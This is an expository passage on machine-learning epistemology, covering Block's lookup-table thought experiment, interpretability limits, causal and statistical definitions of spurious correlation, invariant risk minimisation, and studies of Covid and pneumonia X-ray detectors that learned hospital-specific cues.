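Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a far larger predictor that works nothing out. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour. Programmers list all those in which the second speaker's contributions make sense, and a machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats this for each new sentence, using the conversations that match the whole exchange so far. It would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. He allows that Martians with quite different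 inner workings could be intelligent, and claims only that some processes, such as this one, rule intelligence out.

Philosophers have raised several objections to Block's example. One is that the list would be absurdly long. By Block's own rough count, it would have some 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine need only be logically possible, since his target is a definition of intelligence. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, notes that the resources such a table requires grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, which leaves open whether a program of feasible size could pass without intelligence. Block answers objections of this kind by arguing that anyone who adds a limit on resources is already judging the machine by what goes on inside it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies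 that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that the table is obviously unintelligent. If a program could model a human mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into a table that stores responses instead of calculating them. McDermott thinks we should then grant the table any mental states we would grant the program.

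Block's table does less damage to the idea that right answers need good grounds, whatever it shows about intelligence. A child who has memorised that 7 × 8 is 56 hasn't worked it out, but she isn't right by luck, because whoever made her multiplication table did the multiplying. Block's machine likewise gets its grounds from whoever made its table. Suppose instead that someone had filled in the table by rolling dice, and every entry happened to be sensible. That machine would be right by luck, even though its table would be identical to the original. We could tell the two tables apart only by knowing where their entries came from.

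Language models are probably not lookup tables. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), behavioural tests can't strictly rule out that a model just looks up stored patterns, but they make this highly implausible in the cases the paper discusses.

### The two skulls

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that have the same outputs but differ internally. Each draws a skull by taking the position of a pixel and outputting a colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every input. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. The team gave the second network the same architecture but random starting weights, and trained it conventionally to copy the first one's picture, which produced an effectively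 identical image.

Because the inputs are just positions, one can also draw each neuron's activity as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output layer, and the earlier layers show a disorganised patchwork. Changing a single number in the bred network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas doing so in the trained network only distorts the picture.

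Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's condition a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because pieces that should be independent affect one another. Since order could be spread over combinations of neurons, they also tested recombinations of the neurons' activity and changed many weights at once in random directions, and still found disorder.

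They call the trained skull an "imposter", even though the network draws it perfectly. They care because a network that has not represented the symmetry of a skull is badly placed to learn a different one. Newer work gives some support to the idea that internal order helps learning. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a network on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round at 97. An ordinary network fitted its training problems in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve problems it had not seen. Sheppard and colleagues then added a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, and rewarded the first for being compressible. In the median comparison, the rewarded network solved the unseen problems in about a twelfth as many steps. But the ordinary network eventually solved them too, so this is evidence about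 how quickly networks learn, and it does not show that a finished network's answers have bad grounds.

Reasoning can also be disorderly and still have good grounds. Kumar and colleagues cite a study that traced how Anthropic's language model Claude adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum at about 92, and another worked out that the last digit must be 5. Kumar and colleagues count this as a patchwork of heuristics where there should be one algorithm. But the two results together support the answer, because 95 is the only number near 92 that ends in 5, and the method always works if the estimate is within 4 of the true sum.

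### What a faithful explanation leaves open

Scientists often train a network on data about some phenomenon, use an explanation method to find out what the network relies on, and treat the result as a discovery about the phenomenon. Oh and Jin argue that this inference fails even when the predictor is perfectly reliable and the explanation is perfectly faithful. They write f for the phenomenon, h* for the predictor that approximates it, and g* for an explanation of the predictor. The predictor is reliable if the outputs of h* match the outcomes of f, and the explanation is faithful if g* correctly describes what h* computes. Neither condition requires h* to have the same causal or mechanistic organisation as f.

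Suppose two predictors match a phenomenon on every input, but only one uses the mechanism that nature uses. Both are perfectly reliable, and both can have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who happens to have the first, and reads its explanation as an account of nature, believes something true. But she is right by luck, like the person looking at the stopped clock, because with the second she would have had an equally reliable predictor and an equally faithful explanation, and believed something false.

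The argument is sound but easy to overextend. Perfect agreement does show something about the phenomenon, which in Vandenburgh's example is that the right answer never varies with y. It does not show how the inputs lead to the answer, or whether they cause the outcome or are only signs of it.

One reply is to build the known causal structure into the predictor, so that it must reach its answer through the right intermediate steps. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a predictor may describe the world, but they point out that the designers put that structure there. The constraint also stops at some level of detail. A designer could force a Covid detector to identify signs in the lungs before diagnosing from them, but the network could still identify those signs in its own way. Constraining every detail would leave it nothing to discover. A scientist may not mind this much,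 since accounts of mechanisms in biology also stop at some level of detail, and getting the main steps right is enough to prevent the detector from using position as a proxy for disease.

### Predicting and explaining

Oh and Jin agree with Durán that none of this matters if one only wants predictions. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, finds the same division between prediction and explanation in cancer genomics. The best-performing models use so many features that biologists can't translate them into an account of how genes and processes fit together, so the models fail as mechanistic explanations. They can still sort tumours into molecular classes, which biologists can check against clinical and laboratory measurements. Ratti traces this focus on prediction to pioneers of machine learning such as Leo Breiman, who in 2001 described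 the aim as finding a function that predicts well, whether or not it reveals how the variables are related. He also warns that the tools can change a science's aims, because biologists who adopt them may drift from explaining towards classifying.

So each side is right about different uses. If a predictor is correct on every possible input and a hospital wants only diagnoses from it, its reasoning is not defective just because it is unusual. Someone who wants to design a drug, or to know what would happen if part of the process were altered, needs to understand the mechanism, and even perfect accuracy doesn't provide that. The detector that relies on body position is an intermediate case. The hospital wants only predictions from it, but has to know how it works to foresee that a new way of positioning patients would break it.

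Oh and Jin say scientists can still use explanations more modestly, as suggestions of how a phenomenon might work. These suggestions need outside support from theory or experiment. For example, a faithful explanation of the Covid detector would include the markers alongside the cloudy lungs, and only someone who knew about X-rays could tell which was worth pursuing.

### Finding out which features a predictor uses

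All this assumes faithful explanations, which are hard to get. Attribution methods, such as saliency maps, give each feature a share of the credit for an output. One popular method, SHAP, is based on switching features from a baseline value to their actual value one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change each one makes. Suppose x and y are both 1 in Vandenburgh's predictor, with a baseline of 0 for each. If x goes first, it adds 1 to z and y then adds 0.3. If y goes first, it adds nothing and x then adds 1.3. The averages are 1.15 for x and 0.15 for y. The same procedure applied to the final answer instead of z gives 1 for x and 0 for y. Both results are correct, one for the calculation and the other for the answer, but anyone who confuses them could mistake the 0.15 for evidence of a shortcut.

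A more direct method is to change one feature and see whether the output changes, as DeGrave and his colleagues did when they swapped the markers. D'Amour and colleagues use such tests to distinguish predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data. The method can miss features when either one alone is enough to produce the output. For example, a detector might output "Covid" if it finds either a certain marker or cloudy lungs. On an image with both, removing just one doesn't change the output, so each test suggests that the feature is irrelevant. Changing both at once would show that they matter, but thirty features have more than a billion combinations. Investigators can also only change features they have thought of, and an edited image may be unlike anything the predictor would receive in practice.

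The third approach is to trace the computation inside the network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether a feature can be read from a network's internal state from whether later steps use it. A network might record a patient's sex in an easily readable form and never use it in the diagnosis, so finding where a feature is recorded is not enough. To find out whether the network uses the feature, one has to alter the internal state and watch the output.

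Researchers who want to explain a network's behaviour often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces that behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that the field's own criteria don't pick out a single explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, several matched the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

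*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) follows this up by varying seven choices that an analyst has to make, keeping each one defensible, and finds that the evidence from circuits does not hold up across these variations. The circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they can't be dismissed as different descriptions of one mechanism. The paper also cites earlier work by Miller and colleagues, who found that faithfulness scores partly reflect the researcher's method. Oh and Jin assumed perfect faithfulness for the sake of argument, but in practice nobody can yet measure it cleanly. This problem affects a result like the marker swap less, because the output changed when the marker did, whichever circuit was responsible.

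## Causal and statistical definitions of a spurious correlation

The marker swap showed that the Covid detector used the letters at the edge of the film, but not what is wrong with using them. The usual answer is that the marker's correlation with the disease is spurious, but so far "spurious" has only meant that a predictor should not rely on the correlation. Statisticians have a stricter definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. If this definition also identified bad reasoning, we could tell a predictor's good grounds from its bad ones by checking which correlations are causal.

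### From Pearson to Pearl

Karl Pearson introduced the term "spurious correlation" in 1897 for a problem with ratios. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* illustrates it with bones. Someone repeatedly measures three human bones and groups the measurements in threes at random, so the lengths in each group are unrelated. She then divides the first two lengths in each group by the third. The two ratios will be correlated because an unusually short third bone makes both of them large. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the coefficients of variation of the three lengths (the standard deviation divided by the mean), the correlation is about v₃² / √((v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²)). When all three coefficients are equal, it is about 0.5.

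Pearson also applied the word "spurious" to correlations that come from mixing unlike groups, in a passage the computer scientist Judea Pearl quotes on a lecture slide called *Pearson's Shock*. Suppose a developer combines two collections of 1,000 X-rays each. In one, 10 per cent of the patients are ill and 10 per cent of the films have a round marker. In the other, both figures are 90 per cent. Within each collection, the marker is unrelated to illness. But in the combined set, 82 per cent of the films with a marker come from ill patients, compared with 18 per cent of those without one.

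Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, examined a different kind of case. Two quantities that drift over a few decades will often rise or fall together for no reason. Moneda (2021), in *Spurious correlation, machine learning, and causality*, quotes Yule's verdict that such a correlation is "simply a fluke", which would disappear if we watched the quantities for much longer. According to The New Atlantis' *Correlation, Causation, and Confusion*, the statistician Ronald Fisher gave the example of apple imports and the divorce rate when he wrongly argued that the link between smoking and lung cancer might not be causal either.

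Aldrich (1995), in *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule*, credits Pearson and Yule with the main interpretations of correlation that statisticians have used since. But their examples of spurious correlation share little except that neither quantity affects the other. Herbert Simon argued in 1954 that the problem required a precise definition of causality. Suppes, in *Problems of Causal Analysis in the Social Sciences*, cites Simon's discussion and gives the test statisticians commonly use: a correlation is spurious if it vanishes when we hold a third variable constant. The correlation between round markers and illness is spurious by this test, because it vanishes within each collection.

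This test alone cannot show that a correlation is spurious. Suppose rain causes road accidents only by making the roads wet. If we compare only days on which the roads were equally wet, the correlation between rain and accidents will vanish, even though rain does cause accidents. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern. In a fork, X ← Z → Y, Z causes both X and Y. In a chain, X → Z → Y, X causes Y through Z. In both, X and Y are correlated but become independent once we hold Z fixed. Telling a fork from a chain therefore requires knowledge of the causal order that the correlations do not provide.

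According to Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle, published in 1956, if X and Y are statistically dependent, then some variable Z causes both, and X and Y are independent given Z. Z may be X or Y itself. Moneda gives the example of ice cream consumption and crime, which are correlated because hot weather causes both. In hot weather, people eat more ice cream and also spend more time in public places.

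Pearl later defined spurious association using patterns of dependence and the order of events. As Moneda presents it, X and Y are spuriously associated if they are dependent in some context S (a set of other variables at fixed values, possibly empty), X comes before Y, and some variable Z is, in that context, dependent on X but independent of Y. Suppose ice cream sales in the afternoon are correlated with crime in the evening, and shops cut the price of ice cream on days chosen at random. The price cuts raise sales but are not correlated with crime. If eating ice cream caused crime, there should be more crime on the days with price cuts. Concluding that it doesn't cause crime assumes that the price cuts have no second effect on crime that exactly cancels the first.

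### Chance, confounding and selection

Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, summarise the statistical definition as a non-causal correlation that arises by chance or through a third variable. As an example of chance, they show a correlation between the phase of the moon and air quality that disappears in a new sample. More data or a held-out test will generally expose such a correlation, since one that arose by chance in the training examples is unlikely to recur in new data.

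A third variable can produce a non-causal correlation in two ways, and in either case a larger sample from the same source does not remove the correlation. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) illustrates both with online reviews. Suppose people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothing, so they write more positive reviews and mark more reviews as helpful. Positive reviews will then tend to get more "helpful" votes, even if positivity does not make a review more helpful. This is confounding, in which an unobserved common cause affects both quantities.

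In selection, a case enters the sample only if it meets a condition that depends on both quantities. Suppose half of all horror films and half of all romantic comedies are excellent, and a developer uses only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, every horror film in the sample will be excellent, compared with about half of the romantic comedies. Genre then predicts quality in the sample but not among all films. Moneda points out that Reichenbach's principle does not cover this case, because genre and quality have a common effect (being in the sample) and need not have a common cause.

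DeGrave's colleague Janizek called the Covid data an extreme case of confounding. The term "selection" describes the data at least as well, because the developers created the link between marker and disease by taking positive and negative images from different sources.

### Invariance across environments

Developers seldom know the causes behind their data, so some look for a measurable sign of causation. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, suggest that spurious correlations are those we cannot expect to hold as they did in the past. They start from data collected in several environments, such as different hospitals, countries or years. If 80 per cent of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90 per cent in another's, the link between cows and grass is strong but variable, which suggests that a predictor should ignore it. Developers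 usually pool and shuffle such data, which destroys the evidence of which links vary.

In their definition, a set of features is invariant if a single rule for predicting the answer from them is the best possible rule in every environment. For the common loss functions, this means that the average answer for given feature values, E[Y | Φ(X) = h], is the same in every environment, where Φ(X) denotes the features that the predictor extracts from the input X.

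They explain the idea with three variables. X₁ is random with variance s. Y equals X₁ plus independent noise, also of variance s. X₂ equals Y plus independent noise of variance 1. X₁ therefore causes Y, Y causes X₂, and the environments differ in s. We predict Y with a weighted sum of the features. With X₁ alone, the best coefficient is always 1. With X₂ alone, it is s/(s + ½). With both features, it is 1/(s + 1) on X₁ and s/(s + 1) on X₂. The table gives these coefficients for two environments, and each rule's average squared error in the environment it was fitted to.

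| Features used | Coefficients at s = 1 | Coefficients at s = 4 | Error at s = 1 | Error at s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| X₂ alone | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Only the causal rule, which predicts Y from its cause alone, is the same in both environments, but it is also the least accurate in both. At s = 4, its error is five times that of the rule that uses both features. Even if we fit the two-feature rule at s = 4 and use it at s = 1, where its coefficients are wrong, its error is 0.68, compared with 1 for the causal rule. The causal rule is more accurate than this fitted rule only when s is below two-thirds or when something interferes with X₂ directly. If a faulty instrument set X₂ to a million, the rule fitted at s = 4 would predict about 800,000 for Y, while the causal rule's prediction would not change.

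Arjovsky and colleagues connect invariance with causation because of this kind of interference. They count any change to how the features arise as an environment, provided that the average value of Y given its direct causes stays the same and its noise stays within bounds. A predictor is then invariant across all environments if and only if it uses only the direct causes of Y. This result is correct, but it depends on which changes are permitted. Only the causes of Y are reliable here because everything except the mechanism that produces Y may change without limit.

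To find invariant features, they add a penalty to the usual training loss. For each environment, the penalty measures whether multiplying the predictor's output by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss there. If it would, the predictor is not the best possible for that environment. They tested the method on images of handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images and coloured the digits red or green. The colour matched the label for 80 per cent of images in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, but for only 10 per cent in the test environment. An ordinary network classified 87.4 per cent of the training images correctly but only 17.1 per cent of the test images, so it had mostly learned the colour. With the penalty, the figures were 70.8 and 66.9 per cent, not far below 75 per cent,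 the highest accuracy possible from shape alone.

### Changing one property and nothing else

Comparing environments requires data from more than one. Veitch and colleagues instead ask what a predictor would have done with the same case if some irrelevant property had been different. Let Z be that property, such as the style of the marker, and let X(z) be the input we would have seen if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if its output is the same whichever value Z takes, so that f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for any z and z′. DeGrave and colleagues ran this kind of test when they swapped the markers, and the detector's output changed.

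Swapping a letter is easy, but nobody has a general way to make a film review more positive without changing anything else. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive patterns that a counterfactually invariant predictor must show in ordinary data. These patterns depend on the direction of causation.

For a Covid detector, the disease causes the appearance of the film, so the prediction runs from effect to cause. The detector's output must then be independent of the marker both among patients who have the disease and among those who do not (f(X) ⊥ Z | Y). In the mixture of two collections described above, a perfect detector would satisfy this condition but not the simpler one that the output be independent of the marker overall (f(X) ⊥ Z), because 82 per cent of the films with a round marker come from ill patients. Enforcing the simpler condition would therefore train the detector to make mistakes.

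For the "helpful" votes, the prediction runs from cause to effect, since readers vote after reading the text. If confounding produces the link between sentiment and votes, the simpler condition applies, and predictions should have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews. If selection produces the link, and nothing else links them, the condition within each label applies again. So a developer has to know where a correlation came from before choosing a test for it.

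Veitch and colleagues tested this by training a language model on Amazon clothing reviews while penalising departures from one condition or the other. In one experiment, they added a meaningless suffix, correlated with the star rating, to "the" and "a", then switched the suffix in each review. The lowest share of predictions that changed was 1.4 per cent with the condition that fits the causal direction and 2.8 per cent with the mismatched condition, where accuracy also suffered. In another experiment, they trained a model to identify whether a product was clothing, then swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. The mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to these swaps than no penalty did.

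Passing the test does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. If swapping markers raised the output for some patients and lowered it for others, the overall distributions could match even though the marker affected every prediction. Counterfactual invariance can also be too strict. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful for that reason. A predictor that is counterfactually invariant to sentiment must also ignore the effect of enthusiasm on length, even if length predicts helpfulness everywhere.

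The definition also requires care when a feature's meaning depends on its context. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish two kinds of feature that researchers had been calling spurious. Punctuation in a review is irrelevant to whether the review is positive, so a model should ignore it. In the paper's terms, it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. A negation word such as "not" is necessary but not sufficient, because its effect depends on the words around it, as in "not good" and "not bad". Even an ideal reader relies on "not", so training a model to ignore it would make the model worse.

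The MNLI dataset shows how the two approaches fit together. The task is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, and pairs with a negation word in the second sentence are much more often contradictions. An annotator asked to contradict "The man is asleep" could write "The man is not asleep" or "The man is awake". A good model classifies both as contradictions, so it is invariant to her choice, yet it has to use the "not" to get the first one right. Deleting "not" from her first sentence is a different change, because it turns a contradiction into a repetition. When Veitch and colleagues applied the condition within each label to MNLI, accuracy rose sharply on the worst-performing combination of label and negation, with little loss of overall accuracy.

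### Symptoms, tides and the causal standard

On the simplest causal standard, a predictor reasons validly only if it uses only causes of what it predicts. Medical diagnosis is a counterexample. Cloudy lungs are an effect of Covid, yet a radiologist has good reason to infer the disease from them. A doctor restricted to causes would have to diagnose Covid from the patient's exposure to the virus and prior health, without examining her. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) note more generally that ignoring symptoms discards important information.

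Applying the standard to the same X-ray also gives different results depending on where the label comes from. In the dialogue that closes their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that the pixels are a cause of the label when people label images by looking at them, but not when the input is an X-ray and the label comes from a biopsy. DeGrave and his colleagues used both kinds of label for their Spanish images, first laboratory tests and then radiologists' notes. Cloudy lungs would be an effect of the label when it comes from a laboratory test and a cause of it when it comes from a radiologist's notes, even though a detector could read them the same way.

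A looser standard would require only invariance, which some effects have. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, imagine predicting skin cancer in a population with a different skin tone from the one in the training data. One symptom looks different in the new population, so its link with cancer changes. Another may look the same in both. If it does, a predictor that uses this symptom and the causes of cancer is as invariant as one that uses the causes alone, and probably more accurate. This is consistent with the result that only direct causes are invariant across all environments, because the example has only two populations and the second symptom happens not to change between them.

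Tides and moonlight are a harder case, since neither causes the other. The phase of the moon determines both the range of the tide and the brightness of the night, and as Bell and Wang note, changing the tide would not change the light. The correlation is spurious by the statistical definition. But it is stable, and they think a model that predicted changes in the tide from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well. Such a model would also have good grounds, because a very bright night is evidence that the moon is nearly full, and a nearly full moon is evidence of a large tide.

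The tide example and the Covid marker differ in how easily the correlation could break. The moon will go on governing both the tide and the light, although a floodlit harbour would mislead a predictor that measured brightness there. The marker went with disease only because of where developers found their images, and it stopped doing so at the next hospital. We would miss this difference if we asked only that a causal explanation connect the feature with the answer, whether directly or through a common cause. That test would exclude only coincidences, and the marker would pass because its correlation with disease in the training data can be explained. Causal knowledge helps because it shows what would have to change for a correlation to fail, but it does not follow that the feature must be a cause of the answer.

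### Causal features under real shifts

Even if good evidence need not be causal, predictors that use causes might still work better under new conditions. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), using 16 tasks with tabular data, such as predicting diabetes, unemployment or death in hospital. In each task, they trained predictors on some groups or places and tested them on others. The diabetes task grouped people by race.

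They sorted the features using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the answer and it is hard to argue that the answer affects the feature. Four of the 25 features in the diabetes data met this standard: education, sex, marital status and past smoking. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" features also included those that may be both cause and effect, such as obesity. Six more were effects of diabetes, including high blood pressure.

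After training about 42,000 models, they found that predictors using every available feature were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, up to the margin of error, both on familiar groups and on new ones. The causal predictors lost significantly more accuracy on new groups than these predictors did in seven tasks, and lost less only in predicting hospital mortality, where the causal predictor gave the most common answer for everyone. In all five tasks where some features were known effects of the answer, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy on new groups. On the eight tasks where they could run invariant risk minimisation and four related methods, none of these methods beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

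Part of this result reflects how much information each predictor had. For hospital mortality, the causal predictor had five features and the all-feature predictor had 7,491. When Nastl and Hardt used the wider, arguably causal set, the loss of accuracy on new groups was indistinguishable from that of the all-feature predictors in 15 of the 16 tasks. The study therefore gives strong support for using non-causal features in data like these, but weaker evidence that causal features are themselves less stable.

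Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict the theory, because these data probably do not meet its assumptions. One assumption is that causal relations stay the same from place to place. They cite research in which smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California. If causes work differently in different places, a predictor that uses only causes can still fail when it is used somewhere new.

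Machlanski and colleagues reply that the study did not test causal features fairly. In the three tasks with the largest gaps, they found that many features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race for predicting income, were among those whose link with the answer changed most between domains. For many non-causal features, the link hardly changed. They infer that the labels were wrong or that unmeasured variables were interfering, and they criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking stability before calling a feature causal. But if only stable features can count as causal, then causal features are stable by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

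They also ran a simulation in which y = ax + s·(b·r) + noise, where x is the causal feature and r is a set of features they call non-causal. They trained the predictors on data with s = 1. The predictor using all the features did better on test data with s = 1, and the predictor using x alone did better on test data with s = −1. But if the formula describes how y is produced, r is also a cause of y, and its effect reverses when s changes sign. The simulation therefore shows the advantage of features whose relationship to y is stable, whether or not they are causes.

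Their suggestion about unmeasured variables is more persuasive, and Reddy and colleagues develop it. Suppose a hidden variable U affects both the features X and the answer Y, and its average differs between environments. In one of their simulations, Y rises with X within every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that Y falls as X rises. Invariant risk minimisation and similar methods gave much the same result. Adding a feature that carries information about U improved the predictions, even though the feature did not cause Y. On this account, many non-causal features help because they are proxies for unrecorded causes. For example, the rules for receiving food stamps vary between American states, so a feature that carries information about the local rules would help to predict who receives them.

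Their conference presentation, *When Shifts Happen* (2026), compares the three sets of features. With boosted decision trees, a standard method for tabular data, accuracy fell under shift from 81.2 to 69.9 per cent for the causal features, from 84.8 to 76.7 for the arguably causal ones, and from 85.2 to 77.0 for all features. With a plain neural network, accuracy under shift was slightly higher for the arguably causal features (73.8 per cent) than for all features (73.3 per cent). Most of the benefit thus came from adding the arguably causal features to the causal ones.

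Kostin and colleagues consider a developer who has plenty of data from elsewhere but few labelled cases from the population where the predictor will be used. In the skin cancer example, she knows that the second symptom may or may not be stable, so she has two candidate predictors, one with it and one without. Kostin and colleagues prove, for linear predictors, that if the candidates' average errors in the new population differ by Δ, she needs on the order of 1/Δ local cases to choose between them reliably, and that no method can do so with substantially fewer. A difference of 0.01 would require something like a hundred cases. Large shifts tend to increase the difference, so causal knowledge is most useful when conditions change a great deal. This knowledge narrows the choice to two candidates, but she still needs local cases, or a reason to expect the symptom to look the same in the new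 population, to decide whether to rely on it.

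## Spuriousness as a judgement about the task

Statisticians define spurious correlation causally, but machine-learning researchers seldom use that definition. Bell and Wang searched Semantic Scholar and found 713 papers on spurious correlations, spurious features and shortcuts with free full text and at least one citation. They drew 200 at random, kept the 49 that were relevant and good enough, and added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies. Both read these 65 papers, noted why each objected to certain correlations, and agreed on a list of four standards besides the causal one. They then screened the remaining 513 papers and applied the list to the 222 they kept, for a total of 287.

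| Standard | A predictor should use only correlations that... | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | hold in data it has not seen | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | are not socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
| Causation | are causal | 12 | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because many papers appeal to several standards. Papers still differ in how they use the term. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) defines spurious correlations as patterns that predict the label in training but are "irrelevant to the target function". *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes spurious features as those not causally related to the label, and adds that relying on them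 can make a model much less accurate for some groups of people.

The 4 per cent figure probably understates the influence of causal thinking. Bell and Wang quote *Invariant Risk Minimization* as an example of the generalisability standard, but that paper explains in causal terms which correlations will generalise.

### Four objections to one pneumonia detector

Bell and Wang introduce the standards with a pneumonia detector from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). Zech's team trained a network on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 per cent of the NIH images. On new X-rays from the two sources combined, the network had an AUC of 0.931. But a rule that ranked patients only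 by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861.

At a third hospital system, in Indiana, the network's AUC was 0.815. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, so the Indiana result doesn't mean that it read lungs worse there. Its high score on the two hospitals combined came largely from telling them apart, which doesn't help when all the patients come from one place.

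Bell and Wang say that the detector learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the film, in a position that differs between hospitals. The evidence is indirect, because the heatmap that highlights the token comes from a second network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital. That network was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai and NIH films, but even it did not need the token. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

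A further experiment shows more directly that pneumonia detectors use such differences. Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, in which 5 per cent overall had pneumonia. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5 per cent, the detector's AUC was 0.739 on patients from these hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on patients from these hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the gap is large.

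All four standards can condemn this detector, each with a different complaint:

- **Relevance.** A token on the film has nothing to do with the lungs. This assumes that the task is to read the lungs. If it were only to rank these two hospitals' patients by their probability of pneumonia, the hospital would be highly relevant.
- **Generalisability.** Recognising the hospital doesn't help in Indiana, though it does help with new patients at the two original hospitals.
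- **Human-likeness.** No radiologist diagnoses pneumonia from a token, although she does know where she works and how common pneumonia is there.
- **Harmfulness.** The detector may give a sick NIH patient a lower score than a healthy Mount Sinai patient. If one cut-off decided who was treated at both hospitals, she could go without treatment.

The complaints also need different repairs. Cropping out the token would remove one irrelevant feature, but the detector could still recognise the hospital from the rest of the film. Equalising the pneumonia rates in training removed most of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. Neither repair would show which patients the detector misses, which someone worried about harm would want to know.

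Zech and colleagues also describe a possible detector for which the standards give different results. Mount Sinai used portable scanners mostly for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. If other hospitals do the same, a detector that treats a portable scan as a sign of pneumonia may generalise well. Zech and colleagues think it would still have little clinical use, partly because the doctor already knows that her patient was too ill to move, just as she knows the patient's age.

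A model can rely on an irrelevant correlation without giving worse answers. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) considers AI agents that can call on tools such as web search. An incidental cue in a question may lead an agent to run an unnecessary search. The agent then ignores the results and answers correctly. Training that rewards only correct answers will not remove these unnecessary searches.

### Cows, waterbirds and a fish

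Researchers usually explain spurious correlations with a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the landscape and then fails on cows at the beach. Arjovsky and colleagues, who made the example famous, present it as a thought experiment. The real photographs behind it come from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) and include no camels. A commercial tagging service labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99 per cent confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags included water and seashore but no animal, and for another by the sea, its most specific animal tag was "mammal".

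The main experiment in that paper used automatic wildlife cameras at 20 sites in the American Southwest. A network misidentified 19 per cent of the animals in new pictures from the sites where it had trained, and 41 per cent at other sites. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced these figures to 8 and 20 per cent. Removing most of the background prevented about half of the errors, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites, so the background was probably not the only cause of the difference. Lighting and camera angle also differ from site to site.

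Grass is still useful evidence of a cow despite these failures. Most cows in photographs stand on grass, and a person who sees a blurred brown shape in a field reasonably guesses that it is a cow and not a camel. The background is spurious by the relevance standard, as researchers usually apply it to images. It is acceptable by the generalisability standard for ordinary photographs, but not for pictures of cows on beaches.

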